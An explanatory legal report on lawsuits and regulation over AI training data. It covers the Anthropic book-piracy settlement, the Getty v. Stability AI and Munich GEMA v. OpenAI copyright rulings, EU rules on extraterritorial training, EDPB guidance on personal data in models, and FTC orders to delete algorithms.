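Anthropic also promised to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, along with any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. It may keep files longer if another court or law requires it to. It keeps its scans of printed books.

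In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning and keeping of the listed books, and its past use of them to train and develop models. They kept any claims over what a model produces and over conduct after 25 August 2025. The agreement gives Anthropic no licence to download, scan or train on the books in future. Neither side conceded the other's position on whether Anthropic had broken the law.

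Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the books, or 91.3 per cent, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). In total, 350 owners had validly withdrawn in time, which removed 1,802 books from the settlement. Some who withdrew have since sued. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on a blog that follows publishing disputes for authors, mentions lawsuits by a group of 100 authors and publishers.

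By 2 September 2026 there were three appeals. Two came from law firms that want a share of the lawyers' fees. The third came from a class member who objects to the size of the payments, the fees and the exclusion of unregistered books. Under the agreement, an appeal about fees alone does not delay payment to the owners, but the third appeal could. Writer Beware lists no appeal about the models.

### No model had to change

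The settlement does not require Anthropic to retrain, alter, restrict or withdraw a model. One class member, Hale, asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, and another, DesJardins, wanted Anthropic to stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín rejected both requests as beyond the scope of the settlement and the remedies available under it.

A trial would probably not have led to deletion either. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but Alsup had already held that any copies inside the models were part of a fair use. If he had decided otherwise, the models might have been at risk of destruction. British and German courts have since disagreed about whether a model is a copy of what it was trained on.

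Anthropic also states in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. If so, destroying the files removed the pirated copies, and there was nothing to remove from the released models. The Associated Press (2026) nevertheless reported the settlement as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude, which Anthropic has not conceded.

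Anthropic's statement is hard to check. Alsup found that the company had used parts of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi to train various models, but he did not say which of those models it had released. Both accounts can be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi were never released. Anthropic had given the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet of what went into different models, but took it back in April 2025, and the dispute over it was still open when Alsup ruled. Martínez-Olguín quoted Anthropic's statement in her order without making her own finding on it.

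The statement also does not mention Books3, so it leaves open whether a released model learned from those 196,640 files. It covers only particular files, not other copies of the same books. Anthropic bought and scanned all four of Bartz's novels and used some of its scans for training, so a released model may have learned from her novels in a way that Alsup considered lawful.

The pirated files may also have influenced the released models through what Anthropic learned from them. Its engineers tested different sets of pirated and scanned books to see which improved a model most. Over time the company concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, and that well-written ones like the plaintiffs' were the most valuable. Anyone who learned this partly from pirated books would still know it after the files were gone, just as a doctor can use a medical finding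 from an unethical experiment without having the original records.

### What the authors got

US copyright law lets an owner claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving any loss. The ordinary minimum is $750. A court can award as little as $200 if the defendant reasonably believed that the copying was lawful, or as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The totals for the 482,460 books on the list would be as follows.

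| Amount per book | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum of $750 and about 2 per cent of the maximum. Alsup noted that $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2025).

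Several class members objected that $3,000 per book was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. But they would have received nothing if a jury had found for Anthropic. If they had an even chance of winning, a trial would have paid more on average only if the expected award was above about $6,200 per book. Juries can award far more than that, but the award would have had to be upheld on appeal. Martínez-Olguín added that a verdict of many billions might violate Anthropic's constitutional right to due process, so $72 billion was never a realistic prospect.

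The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them about $101.6 million. Writer Beware quotes a calculation that the payment for each claimed book should be about $3,127 after fees and expenses. That is slightly more than $3,109 because nobody claimed some of the books. An author who splits the money evenly with a publisher will get about $1,560. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 books on the list, stands to receive about $21 million.

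Copyright owners received nothing for most of the pirated files. The number of books on the list equals only about 7 per cent of the seven million copies that Anthropic downloaded. Some of the other copies were duplicates, but others were of books that nobody had registered in the United States in time. One author complained that a publisher had failed to register three books, which therefore earned nothing, and would take half the money for two others. People whose books are not on the list can still sue, but not as part of this class.

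### Accountability or a price for infringing

On one reading, the settlement shows that the law can hold a developer accountable for how it built a model. Private citizens discovered conduct the developer had not disclosed, and the developer paid a record sum and promised to destroy the files. Publishers' associations told the court that the settlement sends AI companies a message that they cannot build commercial models by pirating books.

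On the other reading, Anthropic paid for infringing and carried on. Some class members argued that the company had gained more from the piracy than it would pay, and that the sum was too small to deter companies with such high valuations. The payment schedule gives this view some support. The third instalment fell due early if Anthropic raised at least $5 billion from investors, more than three times the whole settlement, and Anthropic had raised that much by March 2026.

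A large company can still be deterred if obeying the law is cheaper. Suppose buying and scanning a book costs $20. Seven million books would then cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Piracy would look cheaper on average only to a developer that put its chance of paying such a settlement below about one in eleven. After *Bartz*, a careful developer would probably put that chance higher, at least if it planned to keep the files.

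This calculation leaves out the value of getting the books early. Anthropic had millions of books to experiment with in 2021, almost three years before it hired Turvey to buy them. A developer racing competitors might pay ten times the cost of the books for that head start, and the settlement did not take it away. The $20 is also only the price of a printed copy and doesn't include an author's permission to train on it. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic never needed that permission, so the settlement encourages developers to buy books but not to seek their authors' consent.

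The settlement freed Anthropic from claims over its past training on the listed books, which was valuable because an appeals court might have disagreed with Alsup about fair use. But Anthropic had to give up the pirated files and got no licence for the future. The word "price" is therefore misleading in one respect, since a price normally buys something the customer can go on using.

The more convincing reading depends largely on what the wrong was. If it was taking books without paying for them, the settlement addressed it by paying the owners of the listed books well over the shop price and requiring Anthropic to give up the files. But many authors object to the training itself, however the developer obtained the books. Those who stayed in the class gave up that complaint about Anthropic's past training on the listed books, and the company may keep the scans.

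## Trained in one country, sold in another: Getty Images v. Stability AI

A country's copyright law covers only acts within its borders. A developer that copies a photograph onto a server in Oregon is subject to American law for that copying, even if the photographer lives in London and the developer later sells the model there. In Britain, the acts covered include copying the photograph, publishing it and importing an unlawful copy. A developer can therefore copy photographs abroad in a way that would be illegal in Britain, then lawfully distribute the model in Britain, unless the model is itself a copy of the photographs.

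The High Court in London ruled on 4 November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's language models contained copies of German song lyrics.

### Why Getty dropped its main claim

Getty Images licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers. It sued Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, for copying millions of pictures from Getty's websites without permission and training the model on them. British law seemed to favour Getty because its exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) covers only non-commercial research.

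But Stability had trained the model on computers outside the United Kingdom. According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), the claim could not succeed for that reason alone, although Stability was registered in Britain and had developers there. Getty admitted during the trial that it had no evidence of training in Britain (Tobitt 2025), and it withdrew the claim shortly before closing arguments. It also withdrew a claim about pictures that the model produced from particular prompts, because Stability had blocked those prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. The judge, Joanna Smith, later stated in the court's order that she had not ruled on the training claim.

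Getty could still sue where the copying took place. It has a separate case against Stability in the United States and plans to use Smith's findings of fact there, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Getty complained that, without transparency requirements, even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their work. A freelance photographer would find it even harder to discover where a developer trained its model and then sue there.

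TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a blog post on the ruling, points out that Britain's stricter rule ironically gives developers a reason to train elsewhere, where copyright owners cannot use it against them. A more lenient exception might bring training back to Britain and make lawsuits there possible. But an exception generous enough to attract developers would also allow much of the copying that owners want to sue over.

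### What counts as an infringing copy

Getty had a second argument that did not depend on where the training took place. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes copyright if it imports, possesses or distributes an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Lawyers call this secondary infringement, and a typical case involves pirated books printed abroad. Under section 27, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, so for an AI model the court has to consider whether training it in Britain would have infringed.

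Getty applied this test to the weights of Stable Diffusion. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright, so importing and distributing them there was secondary infringement. On this reading, it is enough that making the weights involved unlawful copying, whether or not any photograph survives in them. The wording of section 27 gives Getty some support, since it concerns how the article was made.

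Smith's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) accepts that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file can be an infringing copy just as a book can. But Smith held that an infringing copy must at least be a copy. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her finding that training on Getty's photographs altered the weights but the finished model stored none of the photographs. She called it "entirely misconceived" to argue that "as soon as it is made, the AI model is an infringing copy".

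Suppose a painter in Lisbon unlawfully photocopies a thousand photographs, studies them, burns the photocopies and paints an original landscape. On Smith's reasoning, a gallery in London could still import the painting, though not the photocopies, because the painting is not a copy of any photograph.

If Smith had decided the other way, every generative model trained on unlicensed copyright material could have infringed when someone downloaded it in Britain, according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025). Such a ruling would have closed the territorial gap for downloaded models.

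Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. Smith rejected that argument at trial but let the appeal go ahead because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that the case had reached the Court of Appeal by November 2026. A win there would not revive the training claim, which Getty withdrew.

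### The watermarks

Getty won a small part of the case. It prints watermarks across the preview pictures on its websites, and early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added imitations of them to new pictures. Smith found that some of these imitations infringed trade marks. According to the law firm CMS, they were isolated, historic reproductions of the iStock watermark, which belongs to a Getty company, and, in version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, of the Getty Images watermark. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims*, by Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, notes that Smith called these findings "extremely limited" and dismissed a further claim based on the reputation of the marks. She held Stability responsible for the watermarks, not the user who typed the prompt.

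The watermarks show that the model had retained something of Getty's, even if it was not a photograph. A model learns a pattern well when it appears often in the training data, and the same watermark appears on a great many pictures. A safety tester could have noticed the watermark in the model's output, but could not have determined from that output which country the model was trained in.

### Song lyrics in Munich

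GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models do not store particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that the users who write the prompts are responsible for the answers.

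The Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and held that texts of that length and complexity could not match by chance. They concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and was therefore a copy in law. EU copyright covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", which includes lyrics that exist only as numbers spread across the weights.

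OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which, unlike the British one, is open to businesses. The judges accepted that it can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them is no longer analysis. They ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics and to pay damages. OpenAI could appeal.

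### What the weights store, and how anyone can tell

Stable Diffusion learns from pictures that its developer has covered with random specks. Training adjusts the weights until the model can predict which specks were added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure specks and removes them step by step. The early versions learned from roughly two billion captioned pictures, and their weights fit into a file of about four gigabytes. That is about two bytes per picture, less than a computer normally uses for a single pixel, so the weights cannot contain all the pictures.

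However, an average is a poor guide to what happens with a picture that appears hundreds of times in the training data. Carlini and colleagues studied such pictures in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, had the model generate 500 images from each caption, and found near-copies of about 100 of the originals. Memorisation was therefore rare even among the pictures most likely to be memorised.

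A model is likely to memorise popular lyrics because many websites reproduce them word for word. Suppose a lyric is 200 tokens long and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. The chance of producing the whole lyric is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so someone who asks a few times will probably get it. If the model had learned only the general style of German pop and gave each correct token a probability of 0.2, the chance would be 0.2²⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁴⁰. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, provided the user did not supply the words in the prompt and the model did not look them up online.

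Failure to extract a work is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have tried the wrong prompts or a filter may have blocked the answer. In London, Getty had dropped its claim about what the model produced, so Smith did not have to rule on any picture that closely reproduced a Getty photograph. The Munich judges, by contrast, had pages of matching lyrics. If Getty had shown that prompts could make the model reproduce its photographs almost intact, Smith might have found it harder to say that the model stored none of them.

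The two courts also differ on the law. Smith treated weights as the product of patterns learned in training. The Munich judges thought that if a user can get a work out of the weights, the work must be in them in some form. Similarly, a zip file of a novel is unreadable to a person, but people would still call it a copy because a computer can turn it back into the novel.

The comparison suits the lyrics but not most of Getty's photographs, which nobody has extracted. The most defensible position is that a model can be a copy of a few works without being a copy of the rest. Awkwardly, a model's legal status then depends partly on how hard someone has tried to extract works from it. The case is easy when a lyric appears on request, but harder when it appears once in ten thousand attempts, after the user has typed in the first verse.

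Whether the model itself contains a copy also matters for the remedy. Blocking certain prompts was enough to end Getty's claim about Stable Diffusion's output. A similar filter could stop ChatGPT from reciting "Männer", but on the Munich court's reasoning OpenAI would still have a copy of the lyrics. To remove it, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the lyrics or use unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch.

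### Companies that only deploy a model

The disagreement matters most to companies that keep a model's weights on their own machines. An advertising agency, for example, might download the same model, which has memorised a hit song, to servers in Leeds and Hamburg.

Smith's ruling protects the Leeds agency as long as the model does not store copyright works. She did not decide what happens if it does, so the song is a problem. If Getty wins its appeal, the agency could be liable even for a model that has memorised nothing, but only if it knew or had reason to believe that the weights were an infringing copy. A letter from Getty might be enough to give it reason to believe that.

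Under the Munich court's reasoning, the agency copies the song when it copies the weights in Hamburg, so it may infringe before any employee types a prompt. A German court can order even an innocent infringer to stop, though damages require at least negligence. The agency could ask its supplier to promise to compensate it for such claims, but it would still have to stop using the model if a court ordered it to.

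The agency could avoid holding a copy in either city by using the model over the internet, with the weights on servers abroad. Under Smith's ruling, such use counts as neither importing nor possessing the model. This favours developers that keep their weights private over those that let anyone download them, even if both trained on the same pictures in the same way. Remote access would not help the agency if it printed the lyrics in an advertisement.

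### Recital 106 and training outside the EU

The EU has tried to close the territorial gap through its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover the opt-out notices that copyright owners use to exclude their work from commercial text and data mining. Under recital 106, a provider that sells in the EU should meet this obligation wherever it trained the model. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the European market by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

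Quintais (2025) objects to recital 106 in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, because copyright law applies country by country and training is governed by the law of the place where it happens. If a developer trained in Oregon, American law decides whether the copying was lawful, and releasing the model in Paris does not change that. Quintais therefore thinks the recital brings more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). A recital explains the purpose of a law and cannot create a duty by itself, so the effect of recital 106 depends largely on how far courts use it to interpret the Act's requirement of a policy.

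Supporters see the rule as a condition of entering the market. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of scholars take this view, because developers could otherwise avoid copyright by training in a more lenient country. The American drug regulator does something similar when it rejects a foreign trial conducted without informed consent. It controls what companies may sell in America without claiming to govern hospitals abroad.

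That comparison answers much of the territorial objection, but it supports a specific condition, such as honouring opt-outs, better than a general duty to comply with EU copyright. A developer copying pictures in Oregon infringes no European right, so it is unclear what complying with the general duty would involve, whereas the developer can honour opt-outs anywhere.

Even on the supporters' reading, the rule gives copyright owners less than a lawsuit could. Suppose a photographer in Lyon posts an opt-out, and a developer in Oregon ignores it, trains on her pictures and sells the model in France. Regulators could find that the developer lacked an adequate copyright policy. But the photographer would have no claim under French copyright for the copying in Oregon, and the regulators would not pay her damages. Milejska (2026), who examines the EU's rules on jurisdiction and applicable law, concludes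 that developers outside the EU face uncertainty because the EU's global ambitions conflict with territorial copyright.

Copyright owners may have more success challenging what a model does inside the EU. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* discusses a case about Anne Frank's writings in which an advocate general, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, seemed to focus on whether people in a country could access the material rather than whether the publisher was targeting them. If the Court agrees, owners may find it easier to enforce their rights against models trained outside the EU.

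### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice is also about what a chatbot does for its users. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google in Budapest. It claims that Google trained the Gemini models on articles from those sites and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

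Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises. He advised the Court not to answer the training questions. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the right the company relied on covers only online uses of press publications, which do not include training. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

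The exception applies only to works that the developer can lawfully access. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Szpunar would not let developers collect training data from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. On that view, a developer that downloaded books in Dublin from LibGen could not use the exception to defend training on them, though Meta persuaded a judge in California that a similar download was fair use.

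Szpunar was stricter about answers based on articles that a chatbot retrieves in real time. News publishers own how they express the news, but not the facts. A chatbot's answer may infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Getting around a paywall to retrieve the article also counts against the provider. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. These rules apply wherever the provider trained the model.

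The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) also describes some of his views on the hypothetical matters as provisional. If the judges follow his advice to leave the training questions unanswered, they will probably not decide whether a model is itself a copy, and courts elsewhere in the EU will remain free to disagree with the Munich court.

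## Personal data taken unlawfully: when the deployed model is affected and when it must be deleted

In EU data protection law, as in the copyright cases from London and Munich, much depends on what the finished model has stored. A developer breaks the law if it trains on people's medical letters or forum posts without a legal basis. That breach may also make it unlawful to use the model if the model can still reveal those people's data. Otherwise, companies can generally keep using it, though regulators can still act against the developer. A regulator's most drastic option is to order the developer to delete the model, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to do since 2019.

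### The legal basis for training

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, including a name on a public web page. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, needs one of six legal bases. Consent is one of them, but a developer that has copied a billion web pages can't ask everyone who appears on them. Developers therefore often rely on another basis, legitimate interest.

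The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for guidance on AI because those authorities had no common position. The EDPB responded in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes three tests that a developer must pass to rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using personal data. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. The interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own.

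The last test depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public forum would reasonably have different expectations from a patient whose clinic left letters on an unprotected server. A developer can improve its case by replacing names with invented ones, letting people opt out, or waiting between collection and training to give them time to object.

Health data and other sensitive categories need a further exception, which the Board did not analyse. It did cite a ruling of the EU Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that ruling, if a company collects a mixed set of data and cannot separate the sensitive items, a single sensitive item without an exception makes the processing of the whole set unlawful. This is a serious problem for developers because almost any large web crawl will contain at least one such item.

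### When a model counts as anonymous

The Board considers that a model can contain personal data, although some developers argue that it cannot because it contains only numbers. Weights can encode information about a person that somebody can later extract, and a model built to imitate a particular person's voice necessarily contains information about that person.

Under the Board's test for other models, the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A filter on a chatbot's answers helps with queries but does not stop someone with a copy of the weights from extracting the data directly.

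The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators can look at how it chose its sources, what it filtered out, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. They can also look at how well the model resisted attacks. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker tries to discover whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. The Board notes that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to that kind of attack. It also expects regulators to demand different levels of testing for a model that anyone can use and one that only a company's employees can use.

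Safety testers could do much of this work with methods they already use, since it involves attacking a model to see whether it reveals personal data. But they could not establish whether the developer had a legal basis for using the data, because a model may reveal the diagnosis of a patient who agreed to the training and reveal nothing about patients whose records the developer stole.

Critics complain that the Board leaves too much to be decided "case by case", including how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. Suppose a model learned from data about 50 million people, and the chance of anyone extracting a given person's data is one in ten million. On average, five people's data would be extracted. Regulators might disagree about whether that is insignificant, and the developer cannot know in advance how they will decide. Developers face the same uncertainty about which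 legal bases permit the training of generative models. According to the trade news site PPC Land, a March 2026 analysis of 19 guidelines and regulatory actions found that authorities seem to agree on this question but differ deeply.

It makes sense not to set a numerical threshold, because a new attack can make a previously safe model leak personal data. But the Board could have included worked examples with figures to give developers a rough idea of where they stand, without binding regulators to one threshold.

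### Three situations after unlawful training

The Board considers what happens when someone deploys a model that its developer had no legal basis for training. Heron, the imaginary model that memorised a clinic's letter about a patient, can illustrate the Board's answers.

If Heron's developer runs the model itself, the unlawful training may make the deployment unlawful too. Regulators have to decide whether training and deployment served separate purposes and how much the missing legal basis matters to the later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for deployment, it must weigh its interests against those of the patient, who expected neither the training nor the deployment, and must count the unlawful training against itself. A regulator can also order the developer to erase the letters, in which case the developer cannot keep processing them inside a deployed model.

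If another company buys Heron with the letter still in it, that company becomes responsible for its own use of the patient's data and cannot rely on the developer's assurances alone. Regulators will consider whether it checked appropriately that the developer had not processed data unlawfully to build the model.

The result changes if Heron is anonymous. Suppose the developer had removed the duplicate letters properly, and the model had learned how doctors phrase a diagnosis but nothing about any patient. Copying the letters would still have been a breach, but running the model would not involve those patients' data, so the GDPR would not apply to running it. If users then typed in new personal data, the GDPR would apply to that data, but the earlier breach would not make processing it unlawful.

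| After unlawful training | Does the model hold personal data? | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its own model | Yes | May be unlawful, depending on the circumstances |
| Another company uses the model | Yes | May be unlawful, depending partly on what that company checked |
| Anyone uses an anonymous model | No | Unaffected under the GDPR |

Even if a model is anonymous, regulators can still take measures against the developer over the original training, and the Board's list of possible measures includes erasing the model. The Board also warns that asserting anonymity is not enough. National law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

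The rule makes sense if data protection is meant to protect people from exposure, because nobody can learn anything about the clinic's patients from an anonymous Heron. It also rewards developers for preventing memorisation. But the developer keeps whatever its model learned about medicine from the letters. The FDA's rule on trials without consent is less favourable to drug companies.

### A hospital that buys the model

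Suppose a private hospital in Ghent buys a copy of Heron to draft discharge letters and runs it on its own servers. The Board would expect the hospital to ask where the training data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court had found that the developer broke the law. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. Because the model contains medical letters, a superficial check would be hard to defend.

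The hospital could ask for a list of sources, the results of extraction tests and any correspondence with regulators. A typical system card would not give it enough information. If the hospital's system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the provider must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. Regulators can take that declaration into account, but the Board does not treat it as conclusive.

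Two years later, a regulator finds that the developer trained Heron unlawfully and orders the developer to erase the clinic's letters. The developer may have to notify the hospital, which can no longer claim ignorance. If the hospital relies on legitimate interest, it must weigh the interests again, considering how serious the breach was and whether the model has filters that the hospital cannot switch off. A careful check before the purchase would help the hospital show that it met its own obligations, but would not entitle it to keep the patient's letter. The hospital might have to install a corrected version of Heron or stop using it.

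If the hospital can show that its copy of the model is anonymous, it may keep using it. It could still lose updates and support if the regulator makes the developer destroy the original. A sensible hospital would therefore negotiate a contract that requires the developer to supply a replacement model and report any investigation.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT long before the Board gave its opinion. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users, but the model stayed on sale elsewhere. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered changes, including a public information campaign, and the service soon returned to Italy.

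The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The fine also covered the failure to report the fault, poor privacy information, the lack of age checks and the missing campaign. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

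The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the whole sum, and annulled the entire decision on 18 March 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with who had the power to act. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority formally recognised the company's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had begun proceedings and almost nine months before the Garante decided to impose the fine.

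The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were over before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this distinction and held that a case must move to the new lead authority as long as no final decision has been made, as an EDPB opinion of 2019 indicated. Otherwise a court would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority could handle them. Colla did not need to decide OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about the legal basis for training.

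*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by the legal scholars Christakis and Monga, criticises the ruling because Colla did not show how the Irish authority could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. They doubt that it can, and if they are right, perhaps nobody can. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no base in the EU. On Colla's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of those cases by opening an EU base shortly before the first fine.

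Colla had a point about clarity, since a single cut-off date is easier to apply than a test of whether a violation has ended. But a rule about which authority should act is hard to justify if it leaves none able to act. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

So no European court has decided in this case whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. According to PPC Land, Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

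### A proposed European rule on training

EU governments have moved towards making such training easier to justify. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR. A draft from the Council, where the governments negotiate, rejected the idea in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But by 21 October the governments had agreed on a position that includes a new Article 88bis, which allows controllers to rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI model.

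This is not yet law. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions then have to negotiate a final text. For now, developers have to meet the same tests as before.

Sources disagree about how much the article would change. In *AI*, a statement from the privacy campaign group noyb, its founder Max Schrems calls the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that companies' profits would typically outweigh people's rights. KIberblick points out that the balancing test already included in legitimate interest would remain, as would the right to object. KIberblick's reading is the better one, judging by its description of the article, but a regulator would probably find it harder to rule against a developer once the law named AI training as something legitimate interest can cover.

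The Council's position would also require a developer that finds sensitive data accidentally included in a training set to delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from other companies. An earlier draft, described by Agence Europe, would have excused a developer from erasing the data if doing so took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. Under rules like these, Heron's developer could often keep the model and add a filter.

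### American orders to delete models

The FTC has been much more willing to make companies destroy models. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the FTC reasons that a model is a product of its data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained. The remedy is also called algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up profits from wrongdoing.

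The FTC first ordered the deletion of algorithms in 2019, in a case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users under false pretences. The order covered any algorithms or equations that originated even partly from that data. The next case, in January 2021, became the model for later ones. It involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users that face recognition was off unless they switched it on, when for many it was on by default. It also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but had kept them. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

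The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this "an important course correction". He complained that the agency had previously let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to "ill-gotten data", Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report.

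Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, lists similar orders against the makers of Kurbo, Edmodo and Ring. Kurbo was a weight-loss app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed for children as young as eight. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* reports that the company allegedly collected the children's health information without parental permission. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

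| Company | Year | Alleged conduct | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data | Data, and algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and deletion | Photos, and models developed with them |
| WW International | 2022 | Collected children's data without parents' permission | Data, and algorithms derived from it |
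| Edmodo | 2023 | Collected children's data without parents' permission | Data, and models developed with it |
| Ring | 2023 | Let staff view and use customers' private videos | Videos, and models developed with them |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Images, and models developed with them |

The order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, differs from the others because the main complaint was about deployment. Its system compared camera images of customers with pictures of suspected shoplifters, many of poor quality. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused people the system had wrongly matched, and the errors were more common in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years. A safety assessment could have caught this problem by measuring false matches,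 but such measurements would not have revealed what Everalbum had promised its customers.

The Everalbum order identifies the models by their origin and does not specify their size. Face-recognition models of that period typically had tens of millions of weights, and a company with another set of photos could train a replacement in days or weeks. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of weights.

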